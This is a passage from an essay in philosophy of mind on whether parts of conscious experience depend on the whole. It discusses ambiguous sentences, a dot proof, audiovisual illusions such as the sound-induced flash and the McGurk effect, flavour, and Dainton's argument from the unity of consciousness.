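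A holist can appeal to the delay between the taps and the experience of them. If the brain collects information about several taps before the person feels any of them, it might settle on a smooth path up the arm and place each tap to fit. The path would then explain where she feels each tap, without any effect running backwards in time. But the felt location still seems to depend on the path only in a limited way, since an experimenter can make someone feel a tap five centimetres above the wrist by tapping her there. That tap might not feel exactly the same, but nobody has shown that it must feel different.

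### One sentence heard in two ways

A listener may also have to wait to understand a sentence. In "He is heading toward the bank", the word "bank" might mean a financial institution or the side of a river, and the next remark may settle which. Hearing a recording of the sentence with one meaning seems different from hearing the same recording with the other. If the word "bank" itself sounds different in the two cases, then how it sounds to the listener depends on what she takes the whole sentence to mean.

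Philosophers usually use this sentence for another purpose, to show that understanding has a character that no sound, image or bodily feeling could have. Chudnoff reports that their critics say the two experiences differ because different mental images accompany the words. The listener may picture a building in one case and a river in the other. If the critics are right, the atomist can easily answer that an image has joined the sound and the sound itself is unchanged.

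Most people who try it would probably say that "bank" sounds the same both times. In 2011, Casey O'Callaghan argued from such cases that we don't literally hear the meanings of words. If we did, words with the same pronunciation but different meanings should sound different, and they don't seem to. He accepted that a language sounds different to someone who has learned it, but he attributed this to the learner's ability to hear the speech sounds that the language distinguishes. Both hearings of the sentence about the bank involve the same speech sounds, so his explanation gives no reason to expect "bank" to sound different.

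Suppose, though, that taking "bank" to mean the side of a river did alter its sound slightly. We can look for a match elsewhere, as Dainton did with the pointing triangle. Someone beside a river who hears a child shout "Bank!" will take the word in the same sense, with no sentence around it. If it sounds the same to her as it did in the sentence, it does not need the sentence to sound that way. It might still need a thought of a river, and the holist would then have to show that the thought changes the sound and does not merely accompany it.

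Grouping makes a more noticeable difference. "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs" sounds like a list until one realises that it is a sentence meaning that dogs followed by other dogs themselves follow dogs. The words then fall into groups, much as six strokes on a page fall into pairs. The grouping may well affect how the series sounds, but a speaker could produce a similar effect with well-placed pauses, even for a listener who did not understand the sentence.

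The best example for the holist may be *sine-wave speech*, in which a few pure tones replace a recorded voice and follow its main resonances up and down. According to *On Experiencing Meaning* (2017), people at first notice only beeps and whistles, but after they hear the original recording, the same beeps and whistles sound like speech. The change is striking, and a mental picture does not seem to explain it. Philosophers disagree about what kind of change it is. *On Experiencing Meaning* reports that O'Callaghan thinks it is not sensory but leaves open whether it has some other source, such as thought.

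If the change were not sensory, an atomist could say that each whistle sounds as it did before and that the listener now also recognises words. An experiment reported by Robert Remez and colleagues in 2001 gives this some support. Listeners could identify a word made of such tones while also attending to one of the tones, so hearing the word evidently does not stop people from hearing the tone. But the tone might sound slightly different once it belongs to a word, and the ability to pick it out would not reveal that.

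### Dots in a proof

Chudnoff thinks that mathematics provides better examples than sentences do. He asks his readers to consider a proof that the first *n* positive whole numbers add up to half of *n* × (*n* + 1). For *n* = 4, one draws rows of one, two, three and four dots, which together make a triangle. A second triangle of the same size, turned upside down, fits against the first to make a rectangle four dots high and five dots wide. The rectangle has 4 × 5 = 20 dots, so each triangle has 10, which is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4. The same construction works for any *n*:

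1 + 2 + … + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1)/2

Someone who follows the proof sees a triangle of dots, and she might see the same triangle printed on wallpaper. Chudnoff finds that the two experiences of the dots differ. In the proof, the dots seem to him "meaningful, open-ended, representative of something else, a portion of something larger". He is unsure how best to describe the difference. He then uses the argument from imagination again. He cannot imagine dots looking this way to someone who is not having a largely similar intellectual experience, though he allows that following the proof of some other theorem might be enough. He concludes that no purely sensory experience could include dots that look like this.

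He has an answer to the critics who appealed to mental images. The dots are grouped the same way in both cases. A reader might imagine larger triangles with five or six rows, but one can begin with a triangle so large that nobody could picture it extended. This rules out detailed pictures of extra dots, but the reader might still have a vaguer image or say "and so on" in inner speech.

The atomist replies that the proof adds a thought about the dots. The reader sees ten dots and thinks of them as standing for a triangle of any size. Chudnoff says nothing to suggest that the dots look blacker or further apart than they do on the wallpaper, and "representative of something else" describes what a reader takes the dots to mean. A reader may also experience one step of the proof as supporting the conclusion. Support is a relation between the step and the conclusion, so this experience may belong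 to the two together without changing the character of the step. Chudnoff believes the difference lies in the visual experience itself. His evidence is that it seems so to him, but a reader who finds only the dots and a thought about them has equally good evidence for the atomist's view.

He extends the claim from sights to thoughts. One step in the proof is the thought that a triangle of dots can represent the first *n* whole numbers. He suspects that this thought would feel different if it simply popped into someone's head. He calls this a conjecture because he has never had the thought that way.

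The thought comes early in the proof, so Chudnoff faces the same problem of timing as the holist about melodies. He compares three people. Ada works through the whole proof. Ben has the same thought at the same stage and then blacks out. The thought pops into Cleo's head while she is doing something else. (The names are added here.) Three claims about them look plausible:

1. Ada's thought has the same character as Ben's, since their brains are in the same state until Ben blacks out.
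2. Ben's thought has the same character as Cleo's, since he gets no further than that thought.
3. Ada's thought has a different character from Cleo's.

These three claims cannot all be true. Chudnoff keeps the third because it is his conjecture. Giving up the first would mean that the character of a thought could depend on events, inside or outside the brain, that had not yet happened, so he gives up the second. When Ben has the thought, he is trying to follow a proof and has intentions and expectations about what comes next, while Cleo has none.

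This solution is sensible, but it gives up the idea that the complete experience of the proof determines its earlier parts. Ben's thought has the same character as Ada's although he never reaches the conclusion. The proof affects the thought only through what the thinker intends and expects at the time, so Chudnoff has replaced a claim about dependence over time with one about dependence at a time. So someone could also have a thought with this character while expecting a proof that does not exist. The atomist can then reply, as before, that Ben has the same bare thought as Cleo, plus some expectations that she lacks.

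### Whether thought has a character of its own

The atomist's replies have relied on added thoughts, which raises the question of what it is like to have a thought. *Conservatives* hold that the character of a thought consists entirely of mental images, inner speech, emotions and other sensory experiences. *Liberals* hold that conscious thinking also has a character of its own, which no sensory experience has. Chudnoff's case of the dots is an argument for liberalism. If he is right that dots can look a certain way only to someone who understands a proof, then some experiences have a character that no purely sensory experience could have.

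Fürst argues for liberalism from her weak, causal holism, which she limits here to sensory experience. She bases this holism on experiments in which stimulating one sense alters what people experience with another. An atomist can accept this holism, but Fürst draws a surprising conclusion from it by considering people whose senses work very differently.

A woman blind from birth and a sighted man can both think that thunderstorms are dangerous. The man may picture lightning, but the woman does not. Fürst adds that if the senses affect one another, the two people may also differ in the sounds they imagine, their inner speech and their feelings of alarm, perhaps so much that their experiences have no sensory quality in common. Since they still have the same thought, she argues, sensory character cannot make it the thought that it is. Either something other than phenomenal character does this,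 such as the thought's role in their reasoning and behaviour, or thinking has a phenomenal character of its own that they share.

A conservative may suggest that people who think that thunderstorms are dangerous share the inner sound of the words "thunderstorms are dangerous". Fürst replies that this sound would also vary between people, and that a stream of sounds does not determine a meaning. If the conservative says that these people hear the words as meaningful, and that this is part of what the experience is like, she has accepted the liberal view. Many deaf people may also think in signs or written words, and some thoughts seem to involve no words.

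The argument works against anyone who believes that sensory character alone makes a thought the thought it is, but it hardly needs holism. One person may think about thunderstorms in spoken French and another in American Sign Language, and the two may have no sensory quality in common even if none of their senses affects any other. A strict atomist about sensory experience could therefore use the same argument. Holism makes the differences more pervasive, but Fürst does not show that it leaves people who share a language with no sensory quality in common.

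The argument also does not show that thought has a character of its own. Fürst recognises that it does not count against conservatives who regard images and inner speech as mere accompaniments to thinking and never claimed that these fix what a thought is about. Liberals who accept her argument can still disagree about holism. Some could say that the character of the thought is exactly the same in the blind woman and the sighted man, whatever their senses are like, which would make them holists about sensory experience, in Fürst's weak causal sense, and atomists about thought. Others could say that everything else in a person's experience also affects the character of the thought, so that the two people's thoughts are alike in character but not the same. Fürst knows of no evidence that the character of thought varies between people as much as sensory character does, but the experiments she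 relies on tested only the senses.

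## When one sense changes another

A sound can change what a person sees, although someone looking at a grey wall would expect it to look the same if a drill started up. In *Stream of Consciousness* (2000), Dainton similarly treated the senses as largely independent, so that what a person hears makes little difference to how things look to her. That December, three researchers in California described a sound that makes people see a flash that never happened. In *Phenomenal Holism* (2010), Dainton conceded that he had been wrong, but argued that such effects are only shallow, because people could see exactly the same thing without the sound.

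### One flash and two beeps

In *What you see is what you hear*, Shams, Kamitani and Shimojo (2000) asked eight people to count the flashes of a white disc on a black screen. The disc looked about as wide as a thumb at arm's length and appeared slightly away from where people were looking. When a single flash came with two or more beeps, people consistently reported more than one flash. The illusion persisted even in people who knew that the disc had flashed only once.

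The illusion depends on the beeps and the flash occurring close together in time. In *Visual illusion induced by sound* (Shams, Kamitani and Shimojo, 2002), the first beep came 23 milliseconds before the flash, and each further beep came 57 milliseconds after the previous one. In a second experiment, with eight new people, one beep coincided with the flash and the experimenters varied when the other came. The illusion began to weaken when the gap reached about 70 milliseconds. At 115 milliseconds, people still reported extra flashes on about 33 per cent of trials when the beeps came in one order, and 23 per cent in the other.

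A larger experiment gives a better idea of the effect's size. *Neural correlates of consciousness in the sound-induced flash illusion* (Rieger, Feuerstein and colleagues, 2025) included 47 people in its main analysis. After each trial, they rated their experience of a second flash on a four-point scale, from none to clear. The table counts every rating above "none".

| What the experimenters presented | Trials with at least a vague second flash |
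|---|---|
| One flash, no beeps | 21% |
| One flash, two beeps | 53% |
| Two flashes, no beeps | 94% |
| Two flashes, two beeps | 97% |

The beeps therefore added about 32 percentage points to the rate at which people reported a second flash that wasn't there. People differed a good deal in how often they reported it. The experimenters excluded 12 other people from the main analysis for having too few usable trials with the illusion or too few without it.

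### Lips that change a syllable

Sight can also change what people hear. McGurk and MacDonald (1976), in *Hearing lips and seeing voices*, showed adults a film of a young woman repeating the syllable "ga", with a recording of "ba" in place of her voice. The adults said they heard "da". When the syllables were swapped, so that her lips made "ba" and the recording was "ga", most heard "bagba" or "gaba". The same adults identified the syllables correctly when they listened to the soundtrack without the film.

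MacDonald (2017), in *Hearing Lips and Seeing Voices*, recalls that he first took the effect for a dubbing fault. Harry McGurk then listened to the tape with his eyes closed and open, and found that the soundtrack was fine. MacDonald reports that the rate of illusory answers in the original study ranged from 98 per cent in adults to about 50 per cent in children, depending also on the syllables. He is no longer certain which statistical tests they used, and the original tapes appear to be lost.

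Recent studies find that the effect is much less uniform than the figure of 98 per cent suggests. In *The McGurk effect is similar in native Mandarin Chinese and American English*, which covers 307 people and nine films, some people never experienced the illusion and others always did. The rate ranged from 14 to 83 per cent across films, while the difference between people from China and the United States accounted for only 0.2 per cent of the variation. In *A deep neural network model of audiovisual speech recognition*, 100 people gave a wrong answer to 56 per cent of the mismatched syllables on average, with individual rates again ranging from 0 to 100 per cent. Their answers began with 17 different speech sounds, so seeing the lips does not simply turn every "ba" into "da".

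These differences matter for the strictest form of holism, which says that parts affect one another because of the nature of co-conscious experience as such. Someone who never has the illusion watches the same lips as everyone else and still hears "ba". Merely having the two experiences together is therefore not enough to produce the large effect that the experiments establish, which seems to depend on how a particular brain combines signals from the eyes and ears. A holist can still say that the lips alter this person's "ba" too, by an amount too small to notice.

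### Dry hands, crisp chips and shifted flashes

Sound can also change what people feel by touch. In 1998 Veikko Jousmäki and Riitta Hari described the *parchment-skin illusion*. People rubbed their palms together near a microphone and heard the sound through headphones. When the experimenters boosted the high frequencies, people's palms felt drier, rather like parchment. In 2004 Massimiliano Zampini and Charles Spence did a similar experiment with potato chips. People bit into very similar chips and heard their bites through headphones. They rated the chips as crisper and fresher when the experimenters made the sound louder or amplified its high frequencies.

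A sound can also shift when a flash seems to occur, an effect called *temporal ventriloquism*. Sharon Morein-Zamir and colleagues tested it in 2003 by asking people which of two lights had come on first. People did better when one sound came just before the first light and another just after the second, as if each sound had pulled the nearer light towards it, widening the gap. They did worse when both sounds came between the lights.

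*The Quilt of Consciousness* lists many more such effects. Hearing tends to influence when things seem to happen, and vision tends to influence where. A moving light can reverse the direction a sound seems to travel. A touch at one place can help a person tell colours apart there, although only sight reveals colour.

### A changed experience or a changed judgement

None of this supports holism if the beeps change only what people say they saw. Someone who is unsure whether she saw one flash or two might treat two beeps as a hint that there were two flashes.

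Shams and colleagues tried to rule this out with trials in which a single beep accompanied two, three or four flashes. Someone counting beeps would have answered "one", but people reported several flashes. They also counted flashes well when there was no sound, so the task was not especially difficult. These controls show that people were not simply counting beeps, but they may still have relied on the beeps only in the trials where what they saw was unclear.

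*Did you see the sound?* describes an experiment that first measured how well people with low vision, and a sighted comparison group, could detect a silent flash at 24 places in the visual field. The experimenters then presented a flash at the same places with beeps. At the places where people with low vision detected flashes better, they also reported more flashes when they heard two beeps, with a correlation of 0.70. If people had been answering from the beeps alone, poor sight should have made no difference. Part of the correlation may be trivial, however, since a person who misses a flash can't see it as two.

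A standard way to separate what people can tell apart from what they are ready to say is *signal detection theory*, which Peng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Altered multisensory integration in pilots*, applied to the flash illusion in 66 people. Let H be the rate at which people report a second flash when there is one, and F the rate at which they report it when there is none. Their ability to tell the two cases apart is then

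d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a rate into a distance along a normal curve. If the beeps only made people readier to say "two", H and F would both rise but d′ would stay the same. With the average rates in the table above, d′ falls from about 2.4 without beeps to about 1.9 with them, which suggests that the beeps do more than that. But the evidence is thin. With d′ unchanged, people should have reported a second flash on about 99 per cent of the trials with two flashes and two beeps, and they did so on 97 per cent. Two slips of the finger in a hundred trials would make up the difference.

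A deeper limitation of the method is that a changed experience and a changed judgement could produce the same numbers. If the beeps made single flashes look a little more like double ones, and double flashes look a little more clearly double, both rates would rise just as they would if people had become more willing to say "two".

Scalp recordings help somewhat. Rieger and colleagues used the same flash and beeps throughout, and compared trials in which people reported a second flash with trials in which they didn't. When people reported one, the electrical response over the back of the head was more negative about 250 to 305 milliseconds after the flash. Other studies have linked this kind of response to visual awareness. But trials that differ in what people report may also differ in how people reach a decision, and the response was strongest somewhat further up the head than is usual for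 this kind of response. In a study presented as a conference poster, Thompson, Shams and colleagues did not sort trials by report. They found that the beeps altered the brain's visual response from about 170 milliseconds when the disc was to one side, where the illusion occurs, but not when it was in the centre. A real extra flash had a similar effect.

The evidence for a changed experience is therefore fairly good for the flash, and better for the timing of lights. In Morein-Zamir's task, the sounds gave no clue about which light had come first, so people could not have improved by using them to guess. The "da" in the McGurk effect also seems unlikely to come from a judgement. Someone who guessed from the lips would say "ga", and MacDonald heard something else before he had any theory about what he should hear. The evidence from the potato chips is weaker. A loud crunch is a good reason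 to call a chip crisp, so a person could rate it crisper even if it felt the same between her teeth.

### Whether the second flash needs the beep

If the beeps really do change what people see, Dainton's argument becomes important. It can be set out in three steps:

1. A person who sees one flash and hears two beeps may see a second flash that she would not have seen without the second beep.
2. Someone who hears no beeps could see a second flash with exactly the same character, for example because the disc flashes twice.
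3. So the second flash depends only shallowly on the beep.

One exact match would rule out deep dependence, so the second step is the one to test. Shams and colleagues (2002) report that people could not distinguish illusory double flashes from real ones, even if they knew what the experimenters were presenting. That would be close to what Dainton needs. The comparison also has an advantage over matching colours side by side, because the real and illusory flashes came in separate trials and so belonged to different total experiences.

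Later evidence is less favourable. In *Observers can reliably identify illusory flashes in the illusory flash paradigm* (2013), people could answer "one", "two" or "different from either". They chose the third answer on 44 per cent of illusory trials and 4 per cent of real ones. Eight newcomers used it on 18 per cent of the illusory trials, while six people who had already watched 1,200 trials, without being told whether their answers were right, used it on 78 per cent. The earlier observers may have failed to notice a difference because they had too little practice or could answer only with a number.

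The experiment compared the illusory flash with only a few real ones. Even if it looks different from those, a holist cannot yet conclude that it has a character that only a flash seen with a beep can have. It may just look fainter, briefer or less sharply separated from the flash before it. An experimenter could dim a real second flash or move it closer to the first until practised observers stopped using the third answer. Until somebody tries this, Dainton's second step is plausible but unproved.

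People sometimes see extra flashes without any sound, which makes it more plausible that the illusory flash could occur without a beep. In the experiment by Rieger and colleagues, people reported at least a vague second flash on 21 per cent of the trials with one flash and no beeps. Some of these reports were probably made by pressing the wrong key. Others may have been illusory flashes produced by expectation, since the disc often did flash twice, and the experimenters found a similar brain response on those trials. Csibri, Kaposvári and Sáry, in *Illusory flashes and perception*, studied an illusion in which a target that flashes once seems to flash more than once because of something else people see at the same time. A holist who thinks that the illusory flash needs a beep has to say that all these silent illusions look different from it. She may be right, but nobody seems to have made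 the comparison she would need to show this.

The other illusions are easier for Dainton. A person with her eyes shut can hear a real "da", and people with dry skin can rub their hands together normally. These experiences may differ slightly from the illusory ones, as there was a difference with the flash. But real syllables and real skin vary widely, and it is hard to think of a quality of the illusory "da" that a voice alone could not produce.

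There is also reason to doubt that hearing the beeps affects how the flash looks. The experimenters change what reaches the ears, which alters both what a person hears and what she sees. *The Quilt of Consciousness* claims that the brain settles most conflicts between the senses before anything becomes conscious. The sound of the beeps and the look of the flash would then be separate effects of the same signals, as may also be true of brown and its brighter surroundings. To test this, experimenters would have to prevent the person from hearing the beeps while letting the signals from her ears reach the rest of her brain. If she still saw two flashes, hearing the beeps would contribute nothing to what she sees. An atomist would then have even less to explain, because no part of the total experience would be acting on any other.

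### Flavour

The sight and the sound in the flash illusion remain easy to tell apart, but several senses seem to merge in flavour, so it might be a better place to look for deep dependence. The tongue detects only a few qualities, such as sweetness and sourness. Most of what distinguishes a strawberry from a raspberry is an odour that reaches the nose from the back of the mouth, even though a strawberry seems to have a single flavour located in the mouth. Anyone can check this by chewing a fruit sweet while pinching her nose. It tastes sweet and perhaps a little sour, and the fruit flavour appears when she lets go. Touch contributes the texture, the coolness of mint and the burn of chilli.

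A holist can argue that within a flavour neither the sweetness nor the odour has the character it would have alone. The sweetness seems to depend only shallowly on the odour, since vanilla can make a drink taste sweeter but so can a little more sugar. The odour is a harder case for the atomist. When a person sniffs a bowl of strawberries, the smell seems to come from the bowl, but when she eats one, it seems to be a quality of the fruit in her mouth. If she tries to recall one while experiencing the other, she may doubt that they are the same quality.

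How much this supports holism depends on whether the flavour has parts. If the fusion is so complete that nobody can distinguish sweetness or odour within it, neither is an experiential part of the flavour, and the holist lacks the dependent parts that her argument needs. The atomist can then count the flavour itself as a basic part, which the tongue and the nose both help to cause, much as a mixture of red and green light on a screen causes an experience of yellow that has no red or green in it.

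If a trained taster can pick out the odour, the holist's claim has a part to apply to, but she must still show that the part's character could not occur in any other experience. The obvious test would be to deliver strawberry odour to the back of the mouth with nothing on the tongue. If the taster recognised exactly the same quality without the sweetness or texture, its dependence on them would be shallow. If the odour always seemed to come from outside the mouth, or if its quality changed, the case for deep dependence would be stronger. Even then, the odour might need only some sort of taste or touch, rather than this particular sweetness.

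James and Lee would probably disagree about whether the odour a taster picks out was in the flavour before she attended to it. Neither shows that the odour would change if it occurred alone.

Crispness raises the same issue, because a chip may feel crisp only when the person also hears it break. The atomist can reply that "crisp" names a combination of a feeling in the teeth and a sound, each of which could occur without the other. To answer this, the holist would have to find a quality in the feeling itself that disappears when the person can't hear the chip break, and that no change to the chip could restore.

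### One event, seen and heard

A person who sees a cup hit the floor and hears it smash normally experiences a single event. O'Callaghan argues that perception can *bind* features across the senses, so that she perceives one thing as having both a visible feature and an audible one. On this view, the character of her experience includes something that a purely visual experience and a purely auditory one would lack even when added together.

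If the sound in a film of the falling cup is delayed by half a second, the picture and the noise may each seem much the same as before, but the noise no longer seems to come from the cup breaking. If this is a difference in experience, an atomist can treat it as a further quality of the sight and the sound together, as Ehrenfels treated squareness. The sound itself might still be the one a person would hear with her eyes shut.

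The holist needs evidence that binding changes the features it joins. Bizley, Shinn-Cunningham and Lee raise the possibility that the flash illusion depends on how likely the flash and the beeps are to seem to come from one source. An apparent whole would then help explain how one of its parts looks, as a Gestalt psychologist would expect. But Shams and colleagues found that the illusion survived when the sound and the flash came from different places. The explanation may still be right, because people can take a flash and a beep to belong together even when they are some distance apart. However, it would explain only why the second flash appears, and a flash of that kind might still appear to someone who hears nothing.

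Spence and Bayne, in a chapter on whether consciousness is multisensory, consider a more basic doubt, that people may experience only one sense at a time and switch between them too quickly to notice. If so, the sight and the sound of the cup would never be co-conscious, and the event would seem unified only because of memory or judgement. This is hard to test by introspection, because a person who checks whether she is still hearing something turns her attention to hearing, and so may bring about the experience she is looking for. The flash illusion doesn't rule it out either, since a signal from the ear could affect what she sees at a moment when she hears nothing.

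Most philosophers in this dispute assume that people see and hear things together. Anyone who rejects this assumption cannot accept holism about sights and sounds, because a sight cannot get its character from a total experience that contains a sound if no such experience exists.

### A separate consciousness for each sense

The philosophers Gerard O'Brien and Jonathan Opie think that each of us has several consciousnesses at the same time, at least one for each sense. In a 1998 passage quoted in *The Quilt of Consciousness*, they describe experience as "a mass of tributaries running in parallel".

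Bayne objects that this makes it hard to explain how the senses interact. If vision and hearing ran in separate channels, two beeps should not make a person see an extra flash. He prefers to think of the stream of experience as braided, and doubts that anyone will find a stable mechanism for each sense that works independently of the others. He cites evidence that other senses can influence even the brain areas that researchers regard as specific to one sense.

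Bayne's evidence rules out sensory channels that are sealed off from one another, but O'Brien and Opie do not need such isolation. They can say that signals from the ears change how the brain processes a flash, and that the result then becomes conscious in vision alone. The senses would influence each other's processing but still produce separate experiences. Bayne himself holds that the brain settles most conflicts between the senses before consciousness, which makes this reply easier to give.

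The same reply applies to a 2002 article on the flash illusion in Science & Consciousness Review, which contrasts a collection of separate sensations with the "monolithic" experience that people actually have. The article concludes that the brain must integrate information from the senses at some level. O'Brien and Opie can accept this and still deny that the resulting experiences make up one consciousness.

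They would have to accept, however, that even if the separate consciousnesses exist, researchers could not study them separately. If each sense produced its experiences alone, a researcher could explain all of visual consciousness by studying the visual system. The illusions make that unlikely, because a complete explanation of why someone saw two flashes has to include her hearing.

Bayne's target is the view that the elements of experience are conscious independently of one another. He admits that it would be "stretching things" to say that interaction between the senses conflicts with atomism as such. This interaction counts against atoms that are each confined to a single sense, but an atomist can choose others. One of Bayne's suggestions is that the atoms might be experiences of whole objects that combine several senses. The sight and sound of the breaking cup would then make up one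 atom, and the ache in a knee another.

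## The argument from the unity of consciousness

The ache in a knee and the sight of a tree do not form a figure, and neither helps a person make sense of the other. But they are co-conscious when a person has both at once. If co-consciousness were enough to make experiences depend on each other, every part of every total experience would depend on the rest. The dependence would also be necessary, because nothing can be part of a total experience without being co-conscious with its other parts. Only an argument from unity is meant to establish a holism that is both complete and necessary. The arguments from colours, figures, sentences and illusions could support partial holism at most.

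### Sprigge and Bradley

Sprigge held that a component of a total experience has no *individual essence* that anyone could grasp without grasping the whole. A thing's individual essence is the full character that makes it the thing it is. Suppose someone knew the exact pitch, loudness and timbre of the bell as the listener on the garden bench hears it, but knew nothing about the tree she sees or the ache she feels. According to Sprigge, this person would not yet know exactly what her hearing of the bell is like. A review of his essay collection *The Importance of Subjectivity* reports that he thought consciousness was both holistic and "decomposable" into features.

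Bradley reached a similar view by thinking about relations. He argued in 1893 that experience begins as a felt whole, and that thought divides it into objects, qualities and relations but cannot put the pieces back together. If the sound of the bell and the sight of the tree are two separate items linked by a third, their togetherness, then something must link the togetherness to the sound, something else must link that new link to the sound, and so on without end. Bradley concluded that relations are not ultimately real.

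Many philosophers reply that a relation is not a further item that needs linking, since linking things is just what a relation does. This is a good reply to Bradley's conclusion, but it does not address his observation about experience, and the argument from unity relies only on that observation. Someone who hears a bell while seeing a tree does not find a third thing that holds the two together.

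Sprigge's case also has two parts. In his general theory of relations, some relations hold because of what each thing is like in itself. For example, one bell has a higher note than another even if nobody ever hears the two together. Other relations, which he called *holistic*, hold because things combine to form a whole. Sprigge thought that all real connections between things are holistic in the end, and this led him to the idea of a single cosmic experience. But the theory does not imply that a part owes its character to its whole, because pebbles can combine to form a heap without owing their character to it.

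Sprigge therefore added a claim about *strong* holistic relations, in which the character of the whole affects each part so thoroughly that no exactly similar part could occur in a different kind of whole. In a 1983 passage that Dainton quotes, he wrote that all holistic relations between things given in experience "appear to be strongly so". His evidence was introspection. A reader can therefore accept his claim about experience without accepting his theory of relations, or accept the theory and doubt that introspection supports the claim.

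### Looking for an unaffected part

Sprigge gave other examples besides the painted eye. He thought that a shape changes in character as it moves to the right across the visual field, and that an emotion feels different in different states of the body. He invited readers to look for any element of experience whose total character is unaffected by its role in the whole.

Dainton took up the invitation and thought such elements were easy to find. He doubted that a feeling of melancholy would alter if the noise of passing cars were a fraction louder or the room slightly brighter. He also doubted that moving a pile of books a centimetre to the right would change how everything else in view looked. He thought a sudden bang would probably change what he saw, but mostly by distracting him and making him look elsewhere. He saw no reason why a bang he was expecting should alter the colours and shapes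 in front of him if he kept his attention where it was.

His first explanation for the disagreement was that too much rapt introspection might lead to what he called "consciousness mysticism". He then suggested, more charitably, that holists might have noticed a real and universal dependence among the parts of experience but mistaken it for a dependence of familiar qualities such as colour, pitch and mood.

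Introspection can miss small changes, so Dainton's examples do not refute Sprigge. But for the same reason, introspection cannot show that every part changes whenever anything else does, which is what Sprigge needs. To support his thesis with more than a general impression, he needs an argument that does not require anyone to detect the changes.

### Dainton's argument

Dainton developed such an argument in 2000, and in 2010 he presented an argument of this kind as the most promising route to a complete and strong holism. To isolate the effect of being co-conscious, he first assumed that it makes no difference to familiar qualities. He knew that this assumption, which he called the Indifference Principle, was not quite true, but it ensures that the argument does not depend on colour contrast or similar effects.

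Suppose, then, that the listener's total experience consists only of hearing the bell and seeing the tree, and that the bell would sound exactly the same if she shut her eyes. The argument has six steps:

1. The fact that she hears the bell together with seeing the tree makes a difference to what her experience is like.
2. This togetherness is not a further experience in addition to the hearing and the seeing.
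3. So it must be a feature of the hearing and the seeing themselves. Each has a *global character*, which includes what it is experienced together with, as well as a *local character*, such as how the bell sounds or how the tree looks.
4. A complete account of what it is like to have the hearing must therefore include its global character.
5. A token experience has its complete character essentially.
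6. So this hearing of the bell could not have occurred in a total experience of a different type.

The first step is hard to deny. The listener's experience includes something that is missing when one person hears the bell and another sees the tree, even if the bell sounds the same and the tree looks the same.

For the second step, Dainton considers what the extra experience might be. It might be a judgement, such as the thought "I am hearing a bell while looking at a tree". But people seldom make such judgements, and if the listener did make one, she would experience it together with the bell and the tree. That togetherness would need explaining too, just as each of Bradley's links needed another link. The extra experience might instead be an act of awareness, separate from the sound and the sight, that takes in both. Dainton argues elsewhere in his book that there are no such acts, and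 that hearing a bell does not divide into a sound and an awareness directed at it. A philosopher who believes in such acts can stop the argument here by saying that the togetherness belongs to the act.

The third step raises the question of how much the global character includes. Dainton thinks it includes more than the fact that the hearing is experienced with something or other, which could remain true if a cloud replaced the tree. The listener hears the bell together with a sight of this particular kind, and every part of the sound is co-conscious with every part of the sight, so the sound is co-conscious with the look of each leaf.

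With the ache included again, the three global characters can be written as follows, where B, T and A stand for the local characters of the hearing, the seeing and the ache:

- the hearing: B, together with T and A
- the seeing: T, together with B and A
- the ache: A, together with B and T

Each line contains the same three local characters, so a description of any one part covers everything in the total experience. The ache only has to be an ache that occurs together with the sight of a tree. It does not have to contain a picture of the tree or feel more complicated than an ordinary ache, so this view differs from the holographic view that Dainton found so implausible.

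A simple list still omits how the parts are arranged. Dainton gives the example of someone who sees a square above a triangle, closes her eyes, and opens them to find the triangle above the square. She sees the same shapes together both times. He treats spatial relations as ways of being co-conscious, so a fuller description of the global character would include them. This fits Sprigge's remark about the shape that moves across the visual field. Its global character changes as it moves, even if its colour and outline stay the same.

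### How far the argument reaches

The conclusion as stated concerns types, but Dainton also considers a version about tokens. He compares the property of admiring a prime minister with that of admiring Churchill, which requires a particular individual. Similarly, if we describe the hearing by the kind of sight that accompanies it, any exactly similar sight could take that sight's place, but if we describe it by the particular token, the hearing could not have occurred with any other token, however similar.

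Dainton allows both ways of describing experiences, but the second has odd results when experiences follow one another in time. Suppose the listener hears three notes. The second is co-conscious with the first and the third, but the first and third are too far apart to be co-conscious with each other. If the third note had been different, the second would have had a different global character and so would have been a different token. The first note would still have sounded the same and occurred with the same kind of note. But it would have been linked to a different token, so on the second way of describing experiences, it would have been a different token too.

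Dainton admits that this seems counterintuitive and attributes it to the strict way of counting. By the same reasoning, if each moment of the day is co-conscious with the one before it, a different note at noon would have meant a different token experience on waking. None of this affects what the earlier experiences were like, so someone interested in their character has reason to prefer the version about types.

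The argument also works only if every part of a total experience is co-conscious with every other part. If the hearing of the bell and the ache were each co-conscious with the sight of the tree but not with each other, the hearing would depend on the sight but not on the ache. Dainton doubts that such a case is possible at a single time, partly because the sight of the tree would then have two features that nobody experienced together.

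### Whether togetherness belongs to the sound

The weakest point is the inference from the second step to the third. Even if togetherness is not a third experience, it may be a feature of the two experiences taken together rather than of each one. Similarly, when two trees stand ten metres apart, the distance between them is neither a third tree nor a quality of either one. Ehrenfels thought of the squareness of four dots in much the same way.

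According to Bayne's *Phenomenal Unity*, two experiences are together, or unified, when both are parts of a larger experience. For example, someone may have a pain in her foot while listening to music. *Co-consciousness*, a review of Dainton's book, describes the two experiences as parts of a single experience of feeling the pain while listening to the music. If the difference in step 1 belongs to this larger experience, the pain may be of a kind that people also have in silence. Bayne also argues from unity to a different conclusion, about whether the parts would be conscious at all outside the field.

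*Three Models of Phenomenal Unity* describes the starting point in terms both atomists and holists can accept. Hearing a seagull, seeing a boat and having a slight headache each have their own phenomenal character, and there is also something it is like to have them all together. This leaves open how the joint character is related to the separate ones. An atomist can say that the joint character depends on the separate characters and on their combination, but that the headache's own character need not reflect that combination.

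Bayne's treatment of a crawling ant illustrates this way of thinking. Suppose a person watches an ant crawl over her skin and also feels it crawling. Bayne holds that she has only one experience of its motion, supported by both sight and touch. She could easily tell motion she only saw from motion she only felt, but he explains this mainly by what accompanies the experience of motion, such as the ant's colour or the feel of her own body. If he is right, the experience of motion is the same in both cases.

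Dainton can reply that a total experience is nothing over and above its parts and the way they are organised, so the togetherness can belong to nothing else. But "the way they are organised" can include relations that belong to the parts jointly. His better reply is that co-consciousness is much more intimate than distance. The distance between two trees does not affect what either tree is like, whereas people experience togetherness. Dainton therefore regards togetherness as neither fully intrinsic to an experience nor fully external to it.

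An atomist can grant that people experience togetherness and still ask where it is found. The listener has both experiences, and she experiences the bell with the tree, but it does not follow that she could find the togetherness by attending to the sound alone, or that the sound contains a sign of the tree.

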